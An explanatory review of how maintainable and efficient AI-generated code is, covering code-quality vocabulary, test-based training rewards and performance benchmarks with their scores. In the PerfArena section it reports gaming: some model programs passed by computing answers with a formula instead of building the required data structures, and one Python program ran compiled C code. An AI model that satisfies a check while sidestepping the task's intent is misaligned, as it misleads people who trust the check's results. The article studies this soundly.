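# Maintainability, efficiency and technical debt in AI-generated code

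## What passing tests leaves unmeasured

AI-generated code is program text that a large language model writes in response to a request in ordinary language. The first widely used tools completed a line or a function while a programmer typed. Many programmers now hand whole tasks to coding agents, language models that read and edit files and run commands over many steps. Researchers and companies mostly check the resulting code by running tests. Code that passes gives the right output on the cases the tests cover, but it may still run slowly, repeat itself or be hard to change later. Engineers use the term non-functional quality for the properties of code other than giving the right output.

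Human programmers also write plenty of slow and tangled code. The cause of these faults in AI-written code is still unclear. They may come from training, in which the companies that build models reward code for passing tests, or from how people use the tools, for instance by accepting a lot of code with little review. The answer matters because a company can change how it trains a model, while a team that uses the model can change only its own habits.

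### What a unit test checks

A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of a larger program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Google's guidance for engineers uses the term for tests of relatively narrow scope, such as a single class or method. A test for a function that finds repeated items might supply the list 3, 5, 3 and check that the answer is 3. Unit tests are usually fast and give the same result every time, so developers can run them after every edit. In research on code generation, the pass rate is the share of tasks on which a model's code passes all the tests.

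A test compares a program's outputs with the expected ones, and only for the inputs included in the test. This comparison doesn't measure running time, memory use, whether names are sensible, or whether a nearly identical function already exists in another file. Developers can add time limits to tests, as programming contests routinely do. But ordinary unit tests use small inputs so that they finish quickly, and almost any method is fast on small inputs.

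### Two functions with the same test results

Both of these Python functions return the items that occur more than once in a list:

```python
def duplicates_by_pairs(items):
    repeated = set()
    for i in range(len(items)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(items)):
            if items[i] == items[j]:
                repeated.add(items[i])
    return repeated

def duplicates_by_set(items):
    seen, repeated = set(), set()
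    for item in items:
        if item in seen:
            repeated.add(item)
        seen.add(item)
    return repeated
```

The first function compares every item with every later item, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for a list of n items. The second goes through the list once and keeps a set of the items it has already seen, so it needs roughly n lookups and n insertions. A lookup in a set takes about the same time however many items the set holds.

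On 1,000 items, the pair version makes 499,500 comparisons and the set version performs about 2,000 operations. At an illustrative speed of ten million steps a second, the pair version takes a twentieth of a second. Both versions pass, and nobody running the tests notices a difference. On one million items, the pair version makes 499,999,500,000 comparisons, which takes almost 14 hours at the same speed. The set version performs two million operations, which takes a fifth of a second, but it uses more memory because its set may grow to a million items.

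Tests can also miss the problems caused by duplicated code. Suppose the list holds customers' email addresses, and a programmer who needs the same check in the billing software pastes in a second copy of the function instead of calling the first. Every test still passes. A year later, the company decides to ignore capitalization when comparing addresses. A single shared function would need one edit and one new test, but now a developer also has to find, change and test the second copy. If the developer misses it, the old billing tests still pass because they check for the old rule, and the company can count the same customer once in its mailing list and twice in its accounts. The risk grows with the number of copies. A developer with a 90% chance of finding each extra copy has only a 59% chance of finding them all if there are five.

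### The vocabulary of code quality

The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 gives these properties standard names. Its 2023 edition, reprinted unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024), divides software product quality into nine characteristics. Tests mostly address functional correctness, the capability to provide accurate results, which is one part of one characteristic, functional suitability. The other characteristics include security, reliability, safety and the two that the duplicate finder illustrates.

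Efficiency, in full "performance efficiency", means that a product does its work within specified limits of time and throughput and makes economical use of resources such as processor time and memory. Whether code is efficient therefore depends partly on the limits specified, and the pair version is adequate for a program whose lists never exceed 1,000 items. Benchmarks of generated code rarely specify such limits. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, explains that they measure running time and memory relative to a reference solution, which is a human-written or otherwise trusted program for the same task.

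Maintainability is how easily a developer can understand, correct and extend code. The standard has five parts for it:

- modularity: a change to one component leaves the others alone
- reusability: a component can serve in more than one system
- analysability: maintainers can trace the cause of a failure or the reach of a planned change
- modifiability: maintainers can change the product without adding defects or lowering its quality
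- testability: somebody can design and run a fair test of whether it meets a requirement

The standard's table of whom each characteristic affects marks maintainability only for maintenance work, making it the only one of the nine not marked for the product's primary users. This helps explain why the pasted function is so easy to ship, since customers who would complain about a slow program never see duplicated code. arc42, a software architecture project, lists direct measures of maintainability: the effort and time that typical changes take, the number and complexity of the parts each change touches, and how often changes fail.

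*The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a report on financial software that Cunningham's team had built, compared shipping first-time code with going into debt. A little debt speeds development if the team promptly repays it with a rewrite; otherwise "every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest on that debt". Cunningham also wrote that immature code may work fine and satisfy the customer completely. Such code can pass unit tests, which don't measure how easy it will be to change. Technical debt has since come to mean any shortcut in code that saves time now and adds work to later changes.

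Researchers can't directly measure how hard a file will be to maintain, so they use proxies. Many of these rely on static analysis, the automatic inspection of code without running it. Analysis tools flag problems as warnings or issues. Some issues are bugs, and many are code smells, which are patterns that work but make code harder to maintain, such as an error handler that silently ignores every error. According to *Code smells, explained* (Bergmann, 2026), Kent Beck coined the term, and his 1999 book with Martin Fowler made it popular. Bergmann describes smells as warning signs of poor quality, not as defects in themselves. Beck and Fowler's list includes mysterious names, long functions, duplicated code and "shotgun surgery", in which one change forces small edits in many places.

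Duplication is code that appears, exactly or nearly, in more than one place; researchers also call the repeated blocks clones. Churn is the amount of code that developers rewrite or delete soon after adding it. High churn may mean that the first version was poor, but it may equally mean that a team is reducing its technical debt through the rewriting that Cunningham recommended, so churn needs careful interpretation.

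Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, which for simple code is one more than the number of loops and conditions. The pair version above has two loops and a condition, so it scores 4, while the set version scores 3. Cognitive complexity scores how hard code is to follow, with extra points for nesting. A loop at the top level adds one point, a loop inside it adds two, and a condition inside both adds three, so the pair version scores 6 and the set version 3. In this case the simpler function is also faster, but simplicity and speed often conflict, since programmers commonly make code faster by adding special cases.

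### How coding models learn

A model is first pretrained to predict the next fragment of text from an enormous collection that includes human-written programs. It picks up the habits found in those programs, including slow methods and copy-pasted blocks. Companies then train the model further, which for code typically includes reinforcement learning. The model writes programs, a scoring rule assigns each a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that highly rewarded programs become more likely.

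The usual reward comes from tests. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, define its two common forms. Let r be the fraction of a problem's tests that a program passes. The binary reward is 1 if r = 1 and 0 otherwise. The pass-rate reward is r, so a program that passes seven of ten tests earns 0.7.

One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of programs for the same problem. It then scores each program by its distance from the group's average:

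advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Li and colleagues used groups of 16. If four of the 16 programs pass under the binary reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If both duplicate finders are among the four, they receive the same score, and the reward does not favour the faster or clearer one. If all 16 pass, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem, however badly written some of the programs are.

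Rewards can also include signals other than test results. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, found that some rewards use similarity to a reference solution or learned scores for human preferences like readability. The survey still recommends making compilation and test results the main reward wherever tests exist, and counting preference scores only for code that works. Tests can also partly measure efficiency when they combine large inputs with a time limit. The largest companies publish little about their rewards, so the claim that commercial models learn from tests "and little else" is partly an inference from open research.

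### Pass rates near the ceiling

The same kind of signal was long used to rank finished models. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of coding agents, consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the project's code from before the human fix, and must change the code to solve the problem. One set of hidden tests fails on the old code and should pass after a correct repair. Another checks that everything else still works. A problem counts as solved only if all the tests pass.

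On September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard with 97.0%, and seven models scored between 95.0% and 97.0%, a range of ten problems out of 500. Vals AI, an independent tester, has stopped running the benchmark on newly released models. Scores on shorter exercises such as HumanEval, in which models write single functions, reached their ceiling earlier.

OpenAI abandoned the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in February, when the best score was 80.9%. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. Some tests rejected correct fixes because they required a function name that the description never mentioned.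 Others checked for features that the description didn't ask for. OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions, which means their training data had included some of the answers.

These findings make the later scores look odd. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed, and OpenAI judged them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Plausible reasons include memory of the published fixes and better guessing at hidden requirements. In either case, a gap of a point or two between the top models is almost no evidence of which one writes better code.

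Harder benchmarks still separate the models, but a ranking by tests can differ from a ranking by quality. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported in July that GPT-5.5 had a higher basic solve rate than Claude Fable 5 on that benchmark (56.8% to 46.5%), but a lower score once taste and design also counted (15.9% to 29.1%).

### Training or deployment

According to the training explanation, faults arise because training rewards little besides passing tests. If a careful program and a careless one earn the same reward, as in the arithmetic above, training does not push the model towards careful code. It may even push the model towards careless code where that passes more reliably. Kadam adds two mechanisms that could make code wordier than it needs to be. Reward models trained on human preferences tend to favour long answers, and GRPO has a bias that lengthens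 outputs, especially incorrect ones. Researchers have not directly studied how either mechanism affects code quality.

If this explanation is right, the faults should appear even when a model works alone on a clear task, where a hurried user can't be the cause. They should also change when the reward changes. If the reward also counts running time, the model should write faster code, and if it penalizes duplication, the model should copy less.

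The deployment explanation attributes the faults to how people use the tools: volume, haste, weak review and missing instructions. It predicts that the same model will produce clean code for one team and messy code for another, depending on what each team asks for and how closely it reads the result. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and named prompt design, task specification and developer expertise among the main influences, which fits this view. If this explanation is right, stricter review or better instructions should reduce the faults without changing the model.

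Evidence will seldom support only one explanation. A model "working alone" in a benchmark still works from a prompt that somebody wrote, and most benchmark prompts ask for correct code without mentioning speed or structure, so a poor result could reflect a missing instruction. An improvement after adding an instruction is harder to interpret. If one added sentence makes a model write the set version instead of the pair version, the model already had the ability and the instruction changed only its default. But training helped form that default, so either explanation could account for the result. Experiments that vary the reward while holding the prompt fixed, or vary the prompt while holding the model fixed, are therefore more informative than surveys of finished code. Comparison with human code also matters, because if a fault is equally common there, the model may simply have learned it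 in pretraining.

### Faults per line and faults in total

Much of the dispute depends on whether researchers count faults per line of code or total faults, which also depend on how much code is written. For example, a team that writes 10,000 lines a month with 20 faults per 1,000 lines adds 200 faults a month. If an AI tool lets it write 25,000 lines at the same fault rate, it adds 500, so maintainers have two and a half times as much to clean up even though the code is no worse per line. If the rate fell to 12 per 1,000, the team would still add 300 faults a month, more than the original 200.

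A study that reports only each project's total technical debt can't show whether the debt comes from the model's training or its deployment. A higher rate of debt on comparable tasks, when nobody is hurrying the model, suggests that training is the cause. If the rate holds steady while the total grows, the cause is more likely to be deployment, since people decide how much code to accept.

The issue rate can mislead because it depends on the unit. If a human solves a task in 100 lines with three issues, the rate is 30 per 1,000 lines. If a model solves it in 150 lines with the same three issues, the rate falls to 20, even though there is more code to read. Counting issues per completed task avoids this problem. Volume can also raise the rate that researchers observe in a finished project. When a team's output grows faster than the hours it has for review, each line gets less attention and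 reviewers miss more faults, even if the quality of the model's code hasn't changed.

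## Runtime and memory on short programming problems

Speed is one of the easiest non-functional qualities to measure, because a computer can time a program without human judgment. Researchers have mostly timed code written for short exercises, usually from HumanEval or the practice site LeetCode, in which a model writes a single function or a small program. Because the model works alone, slow code on these exercises would support the training explanation.

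### How an efficiency benchmark works

An efficiency benchmark first tests every program for correctness and discards those that fail, since a wrong program can be very fast. It then runs the rest on inputs large enough to distinguish efficient methods from inefficient ones, and times each run.

Programs are hard to time accurately because the same program's runtime varies between runs. For *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) submitted the same programs to LeetCode's online judge five times each. For the median program, the longest measured runtime was 26% above the shortest, and in the worst case it was 8.5 times as long. They also cite an earlier project that measured an average speedup of 12% between identical programs.

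They therefore built their own procedure. For LeetCode problems, it calls a function repeatedly on one input for about a second and a half, ignores the first 30% of that time while the language's compiler settles, and divides the remaining time by the number of calls. It repeats the measurement seven times. It records peak memory, the most memory the program occupies at any moment, in a separate run because tracking memory would disturb the timing.

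The last step is to compare the generated program with a reference solution, which varies widely between benchmarks. ENAMEL uses programs that an expert designed to be fast. EffiBench uses solutions that LeetCode users posted in a discussion forum. PerfArena uses the best program that any of its models wrote. The same model can therefore look slow when compared with an expert's program but fast when compared with a forum user's solution.

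### How the scores work

Mercury, a benchmark built from LeetCode problems, collects the runtimes of many human solutions to each problem. Its Beyond score places the model's runtime t between the slowest and the fastest of them:

Beyond = (slowest − t) / (slowest − fastest)

A wrong program scores 0, and the benchmark averages the scores over all problems.

ENAMEL runs each program on several levels of increasingly large inputs. At each level, it compares the program's longest runtime t with the reference's longest runtime r, under a time limit T:

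level score = max(0, T − t) / (T − r)

The program's score e is a weighted average over the levels, or 0 if the program is wrong. The benchmark then reports

eff@k = expected value of max(e₁, …, eₖ), averaged over problems

This is the expected score of the best of k attempts. When k = 1, it is the average score of a single attempt.

EvalPerf collects correct solutions from many models and sorts them into clusters of similar speed. It counts the processor instructions that a program executes, which vary less between runs than seconds do. Its differential performance score is

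DPS = 100 × (solutions in the clusters that the program matches or beats) / (all solutions)

*DSEffi-Bench* (Gong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of Beyond that replaces each runtime with its logarithm, so every halving of the runtime earns the same credit. Under the original formula, 46.6% of the correct programs in the benchmark scored above 0.95.

Suppose a problem has 20 known solutions. Five take about 10 milliseconds, nine take about 100 and six take about 1,000. A model writes a correct program that takes 100 milliseconds. To keep the ENAMEL calculation simple, assume one level, a reference that takes 10 milliseconds and a limit of 20 milliseconds. For EvalPerf, use time in place of instruction count.

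| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond | (1,000 − 100) / (1,000 − 10) | 0.91 |
| Beyond with logarithms (base 10) | (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) | 0.50 |
| ENAMEL | max(0, 20 − 100) / (20 − 10) | 0 |
| DPS | 100 × (9 + 6) / 20 | 75 |

The same code can score high on one benchmark and low on another, so comparisons between models are only reliable within a single benchmark.

### The benchmarks of 2024 and 2025

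In the best-known early result, GPT-4's code took on average 3.12 times as long to run as the human solutions to EffiBench's 1,000 LeetCode problems. EffiBench covered 42 models and found their code generally slower than the human code. According to Kadam's summary of the other studies of the period, Mercury found a clear gap between models' pass rates and their Beyond scores, and EvalPerf found that larger models did not reliably write more efficient code.

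In 2025, EffiBench-X extended the comparison from Python to C++, Java, JavaScript, Ruby and Go. Models again wrote slower code than human experts, with larger gaps in Java, C++ and Go than in Python, Ruby and JavaScript. Programmers often choose C++ or Go for speed, so the human solutions in those languages may be better tuned.

Other comparisons from 2025 found a much smaller gap. Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, cite a study of 298 LeetCode problems that all 20 models tested had solved. The human solutions averaged 74.16 milliseconds. DeepSeek-V3's code averaged 75.64 milliseconds, 2% more, and GPT-4 Turbo's averaged 147.95, about twice as long. Before drawing conclusions about the models from such results, Le and colleagues checked whether the benchmarks could detect a faster program at all.

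### Inputs too small to show a difference

EffiBench, Mercury, ENAMEL and EvalPerf provide two solutions to each problem, an ordinary one and a supposedly faster one. Le and colleagues ran both versions 30 times on each benchmark's tests. The second version was faster by more than random variation would explain on only 94 of 1,538 problems, or 6.1%. The share was 4.3% for Mercury, 5.6% for EffiBench, 6.7% for ENAMEL and 13.6% for EvalPerf, which its designers had built around inputs that require heavy computation.

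The researchers then read 308 of the pairs that showed no significant gain. In 15 pairs the two solutions were identical. In another 84, the "faster" version differed only in variable names, the order of conditions or similar details that don't affect speed. The remaining 209 contained a real improvement, such as a better algorithm, that did not show up in the tests.

One ENAMEL problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The ordinary solution checks every combination of three, so its work grows with the cube of the list's length, while a faster solution uses a set and grows with the square. The longest list in the tests has six numbers, which makes 20 combinations. With 1,000 numbers, the ordinary solution may have to check 166 million combinations, while the faster one needs about half a million steps.

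The 6.1% figure also has weaknesses. For EffiBench, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the "faster" version, and there was little reason to expect it to beat the human solution. Excluding EffiBench changes the figure only slightly, to 7.1% (38 of 538 problems). The ENAMEL result is more doubtful. Le and colleagues count 164 ENAMEL problems, the same number as in the original HumanEval, whereas Gong and colleagues list 142. ENAMEL's scoring depends on large inputs, but the longest list had only six numbers, which suggests that Le and colleagues may have run HumanEval's tests instead.

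They then had language models write new tests with larger inputs. These tests revealed a significant gain in about a quarter of 1,345 problems where the original tests had found none. Among the 209 pairs with a confirmed improvement, the new tests detected the improvement in 45% to 49%.

The larger inputs also changed the models' results. The table gives the share of problems on which each model's program was significantly faster than the ordinary solution. The ranges cover two sets of new tests, written by different models.

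| Model | Original tests | Larger inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.8% | 44–45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.2% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.2% | 17–18% |

On the original tests, all three models' programs perform much like the ordinary solutions and one another. With larger inputs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's program is faster than the ordinary solution about two and a half times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash's is. The study counted only the cases in which the model's program was faster, so its results don't show whether the models' programs were faster or slower than people's on average.

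These findings mostly cast doubt on reports of near-ties. On tiny inputs, fixed overhead such as starting up takes most of any program's runtime, which pushes the ratio between any two runtimes towards 1. The 2% gap between DeepSeek-V3 and the human solutions is therefore poor evidence that they are equally efficient. EvalPerf's finding about larger models is also weaker than it looked, since its tests did not detect the supposed gain in 86% of problems.

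EffiBench's finding that GPT-4's code was slower than the human solutions is harder to dismiss and probably correct, because small inputs usually obscure differences in runtime rather than create them. But EffiBench timed each program only once, and a few extreme problems can dominate an average of ratios, so the average ratio of 3.12 is unreliable.

### Data-science code

DSEffi-Bench instead consists of 1,000 tasks that Gong and colleagues adapted from questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow, in which people asked how to speed up Python code for data analysis. The speed of such code depends heavily on which library function the programmer picks. For example, the pandas library has a built-in function for the running maximum within each group of a table. Calling a small Python function on each group gives the same output but takes about ten times as long.

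Each task has an average of 12 stress tests, which distinguish fast programs from slow ones. On the median task, the slowest correct program took 14.5 times as long as the fastest. The researchers tested 16 models and scored their efficiency from 0 to 100 with the logarithmic version of Beyond. The table shows six of these models, and its last column covers only the 131 tasks that all six solved.

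| Model | Tasks solved | Efficiency on solved tasks | Efficiency on shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66.9% | 71.7 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.3% | 69.2 | 70.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.7% | 65.0 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 50.5% | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Devstral 2 | 43.0% | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 40.2% | 73.6 | 76.7 |

Kimi K2.5 solved the fewest tasks of these six models but wrote the most efficient code. It also leads on the shared tasks, where every model faces the same problems, which largely rules out the possibility that it scored well only because it solved easier tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is not in the table, showed the opposite pattern, solving 56.1% of the tasks but scoring only 54.2 for efficiency.

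The human reference solutions scored 86.6, 13 points above the best model. This comparison favors the humans because the two annotators who wrote the references tried to make them fast, while the models were only asked for a correct solution.

To find out why programs were slow, the researchers compared the slowest and fastest correct programs on 868 tasks. A better algorithm explained 21% of the differences, and choices specific to data-science libraries explained the rest. Among the slow programs by open models specialized in code, 29.6% looped through data item by item where one operation on the whole array would have worked, compared with 7.3% for the leading closed models. The closed models' most common fault was needless overhead, such as loading a heavy framework for a small calculation. Overhead accounted for 45.5% of the cases in which GPT-5.4 wrote the slowest program.

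The code-specialized models averaged 50.2 for efficiency, against 64.3 for general-purpose open models. Several of the specialized models date from 2024, and many are far smaller, so the comparison can't separate the effect of specialization from those of age and size.

### Current models in seven languages

PerfArena has the most recent results. Rua and colleagues tested 13 models writing in C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and TypeScript, and finished their measurements on November 4, 2026. To avoid uninformative exercises, they chose 99 LeetCode problems on which users' accepted solutions had differed widely in speed. They added ten heavier programs from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, a long-running comparison of programming languages. One of these programs simulates the motion of planets over 15 million steps.

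Each model made one attempt per problem and language. When any two models both solved a problem in the same language, the faster program won, and differences within the measurement error counted as ties. A model with a win probability of 50% is average.

| Model | LeetCode pass rate | LeetCode speed wins | Heavier programs pass rate | Heavier programs speed wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.7% | 62% | 100% | 72% |
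| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 58% | 97.1% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 98.0% | 53% | 97.1% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.8% | 51% | 92.9% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.5% | 47% | 34.3% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.1% | 39% | 78.6% | 29% |
| Grok 4.6 | 98.4% | 39% | 90.0% | 45% |

GPT-6 Astra's code was the most often correct and the fastest. Grok 4.6 solved more LeetCode problems than Gemini 3.8 Flash but wrote slower code. Across all 13 models, the correlation between pass rate and speed was not statistically significant on either set of problems after the researchers corrected for testing several correlations.

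The runtime gaps were moderate on LeetCode and larger on the heavier programs. On problems that both GPT-6 Astra and the other model solved, the other model's code took on average 1.14 to 1.61 times as long as GPT-6 Astra's on LeetCode, and 1.20 to 3.61 times as long on the heavier set. Even GPT-6 Astra's LeetCode programs took on average 1.73 times as long as the fastest program that any of the 13 models wrote for the same problem in the same language.

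The models differed little in memory use. On LeetCode, every model won between 49% and 51% of its comparisons, possibly because the programming language takes up most of the memory when the task is small. GPT-6 Astra used the least memory on the heavier programs, but only five of the 78 pairs of models differed significantly. The processor drew nearly constant power on the LeetCode programs, so energy use closely followed runtime, and measuring both adds little for exercises like these.

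PerfArena also shows that scoring each model only on the problems it solves can mislead. GPT-5.4 mini ranks second for LeetCode speed by average runtime relative to the best solutions. But it failed 80 of 693 problem-language combinations, mostly hard ones, and it ranks ninth in head-to-head comparisons on shared problems.

Rua and colleagues reviewed unusually fast programs by hand and excluded five from the speed rankings. All five had produced the right output and passed. Four were for the benchmark's "binary trees" task, which is meant to test how quickly a program builds and discards large data structures. They calculated the final numbers with a formula and never built a tree, which made them 22 to 262 times faster than the fastest program that built one. The fifth was a Python program that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote for the planet simulation. It compiled and ran C code, which made it 64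 times faster than the next solution.

PerfArena includes no human programs, so it can't show whether current models write slower code than people do. Its problems and many of their fastest solutions are also public. The models have almost certainly seen some of them in training, so their code for new problems may be less efficient.

### What the prompts requested

The PerfArena prompt for LeetCode gives the model the role of a competitive-programming assistant and instructs it to solve the problem, without mentioning speed. The context still implies that speed matters somewhat, because LeetCode rejects programs that exceed a time limit.

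In DSEffi-Bench, Gong and colleagues also prompt models only for a correct solution, to see each model's natural style. But the task descriptions keep the intent of the original forum posts, which were all about slow code. In one post, a user asks how to avoid a loop "which is very slow". Many of the tasks therefore imply that speed matters, even though the instructions don't mention it.

Within each benchmark, every model received the same prompt for the same task. Apart from some luck in single attempts, differences in how fast their code runs must therefore come from the models themselves and not from how people used them. This broadly supports the training explanation, but it doesn't show that rewards for passing tests are the cause, because the models also differ in size and pretraining code.

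If companies reward correctness and ignore speed, more capable models should write more correct code but not much faster code. Kadam found a similar pattern in a test of 13 current models, where maintainability and security rose with capability but efficiency did not. PerfArena's results fit this pattern less well, since its most accurate model also wrote the fastest code.

Time limits in tests could account for part of this mixture. They reward a model for avoiding very slow methods, but not for making adequate code faster. Models trained on such tests would learn to choose a sound algorithm but neglect smaller savings. The moderate gaps on LeetCode problems fit this explanation, though none of the benchmark experiments varied the reward to test it.

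The code could also be slow because the prompts did not ask for speed, though the evidence on whether asking helps is mixed. Rua and colleagues cite an experiment in which asking Code Llama, an older model, for energy-efficient code did not make its output more efficient and sometimes made it less so.

Detailed feedback worked much better in DSEffi-Bench, which gave two models their own correct programs, the time each line took to run and a guide to common causes of slowness. After three rounds of revision, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's efficiency score rose from 65.0 to 77.9 and Kimi K2.5's from 73.6 to 88.3, though the share of tasks each model solved fell by about one percentage point. With the line timings alone, the scores rose to 72.0 and 85.5, so Kimi made most of its gain without the guide.

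## Speeding up existing software when asked to

A model that writes slow code for a short exercise may be unable to write faster code, or it may not have been trying to. Benchmarks that explicitly ask for speed help distinguish these cases. Researchers give a coding agent a working program that is slow at some task and ask for a faster version that behaves the same way. Exercises that ask only for a correct solution mostly measure how efficient a model's code is when speed isn't requested. A model that does well when asked for speed but poorly otherwise is able to write fast code but lacks an incentive or an instruction to do so.

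### From an expert's improvement to a benchmark task

Most of these tasks come from open-source projects, whose public histories record every version of the code. Researchers look for changes in which an expert made a library faster, and restore the version from just before. They prepare a workload, a script that runs the slow operation, and confirm that the expert's change speeds it up. The agent receives the old code and the workload and returns a patch, a set of edits. The researchers then test whether the program still works and time the workload again. The speedup is the old runtime divided by the new one, so a job that drops from 12 seconds to 3 has a speedup of 4.

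*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 such tasks from 10 codebases. A language model picked out likely changes and wrote the workloads, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. The experts' changes average 108 lines, and about 60% of the tasks require edits in languages other than Python, such as C. The agent sees one workload, but its patch is also tested on hidden ones, so a patch that speeds up only the visible workload should fail. An agent solves a task if its patch is correct and achieves at least 95% of the expert's speedup. In the original results, the best model, Claude 4, solved fewer than 5% of the tasks in a single attempt, and GPT-4o solved none.

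*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) contains 498 tasks from nine Python libraries for data analysis and scientific computing. The researchers selected experts' changes that mentioned performance and left the project's tests alone, a sign that the changes didn't alter what the code does. They wrote the workloads by hand and used each project's own tests to check correctness. Unlike GSO, the benchmark has no hidden workloads, as *PerfAgent* (2026), a paper on an agent for this kind of work, also notes. The score compares the agent's speedup with the expert's, and a score of 1 means the two are equal. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of 15 models, at 0.225.

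*PerfCodeBench* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a narrower skill. The model gets one source file and must return a faster replacement in a single reply, without exploring a repository or running anything. The 1,854 tasks cover C, C++, Go, Java, Python and CUDA, which is used to program graphics processors. Each task has a slow baseline and a faster reference solution. The researchers constructed some of the baselines and some of the reference solutions themselves.

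GPT-5.4 wrote working code for 71.3% of the PerfCodeBench tasks, the highest share of 20 models. GPT-5 matched or beat the reference solution most often, at a rate of 61.6%. That rate appears to cover only the tasks for which a model produced working code, since one small model has a rate of 39.6% despite succeeding on 4.3% of tasks. If so, GPT-5 matched or beat the reference on about 38% of the whole benchmark and GPT-5.4 on about 37%. Both did very badly on CUDA, where GPT-5.4's code worked on 2.4% of tasks. But in the CUDA example that Jing and colleagues print, the reference solution itself timed out, so the test setup may explain some of these failures.

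### Scoring the same patch three ways

Suppose a workload takes 12 seconds. The expert cuts it to 3 seconds, a 4× speedup, and the agent cuts it to 6, a 2× speedup.

- GSO divides the agent's speedup by the expert's. The result, 2 / 4 = 0.5, is below 0.95, so the agent gets no credit.
- SWE-fficiency uses the same ratio as the score for the task, so the agent gets 0.5.
- PerfCodeBench divides the time the agent saved by the time the expert saved, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The agent gets (12 − 6) / (12 − 3) = 0.67.

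The rules also differ when the agent beats the expert or breaks the program:

| Agent's patch | GSO | SWE-fficiency | PerfCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× speedup | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 8× speedup | 1 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Fails a test | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

SWE-fficiency assigns a failed patch a speedup of 1, as if the agent had changed nothing. This gives 1 / 4 = 0.25.

To combine the tasks, SWE-fficiency takes the harmonic mean of the N ratios, with a minimum of 0.001 for each:

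score = N / (1/ratio₁ + … + 1/ratio_N)

Low ratios dominate this average. Suppose an agent matches the expert on nine tasks but fails a tenth, which the expert sped up 100×. The ratio for the tenth task is 0.01, so the agent's score is 10 / (9 + 100) = 0.09.

### Scores in 2026

Scores on GSO have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 became the first model to reach 25%, according to GSO's winter 2025 update. The newest available scores for named models, from Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page in July 2026, are 44.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 42.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 at a high-effort setting and 40.2% for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.6 scored 33.3% without that setting, so the user's choice of setting can matter about as much as a new model. All of these models are now several releases old, so the best current score is probably higher.

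Claude Opus 4.5 still led the official SWE-fficiency leaderboard in April 2026. LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* page, which collects reported scores, listed a higher score of 0.348 for MiniMax M3 in June, but it included no other models for comparison. There appear to be no public PerfCodeBench results newer than the original ones.

A SWE-fficiency score of 0.225 suggests that agents are far behind experts, but on a typical task they aren't. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, calculated each model's median ratio and the number of tasks on which it beat the expert. Six of their eight models are shown here:

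| Model | GSO | SWE-fficiency score | Median ratio | Tasks faster than expert (of 498) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 0.155 | 1.006 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 0.148 | 1.004 | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 0.225 | 0.986 | 212 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 0.102 | 0.993 | 235 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 0.157 | 0.950 | 228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% | 0.031 | 0.497 | 38 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 matched the expert on the median task. Their scores are low because the ten worst tasks account for 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in each model's score. When Chen and colleagues raised the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, so that no single task could dominate the score, Opus 4.6 scored 0.952 and moved from third place to first.

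The expert's speedup is also a less stable yardstick than it seems. Chen and colleagues reran the experts' patches three times on each of four types of cloud machine. The patches met the benchmark's own standard for inclusion in every run on 411 of 498 SWE-fficiency tasks, but on only 39 of 102 GSO tasks. This check is strict, and the expert's version was still consistently faster than the original on 91 GSO tasks. But a gap of a few points between GSO scores may depend on the machine.

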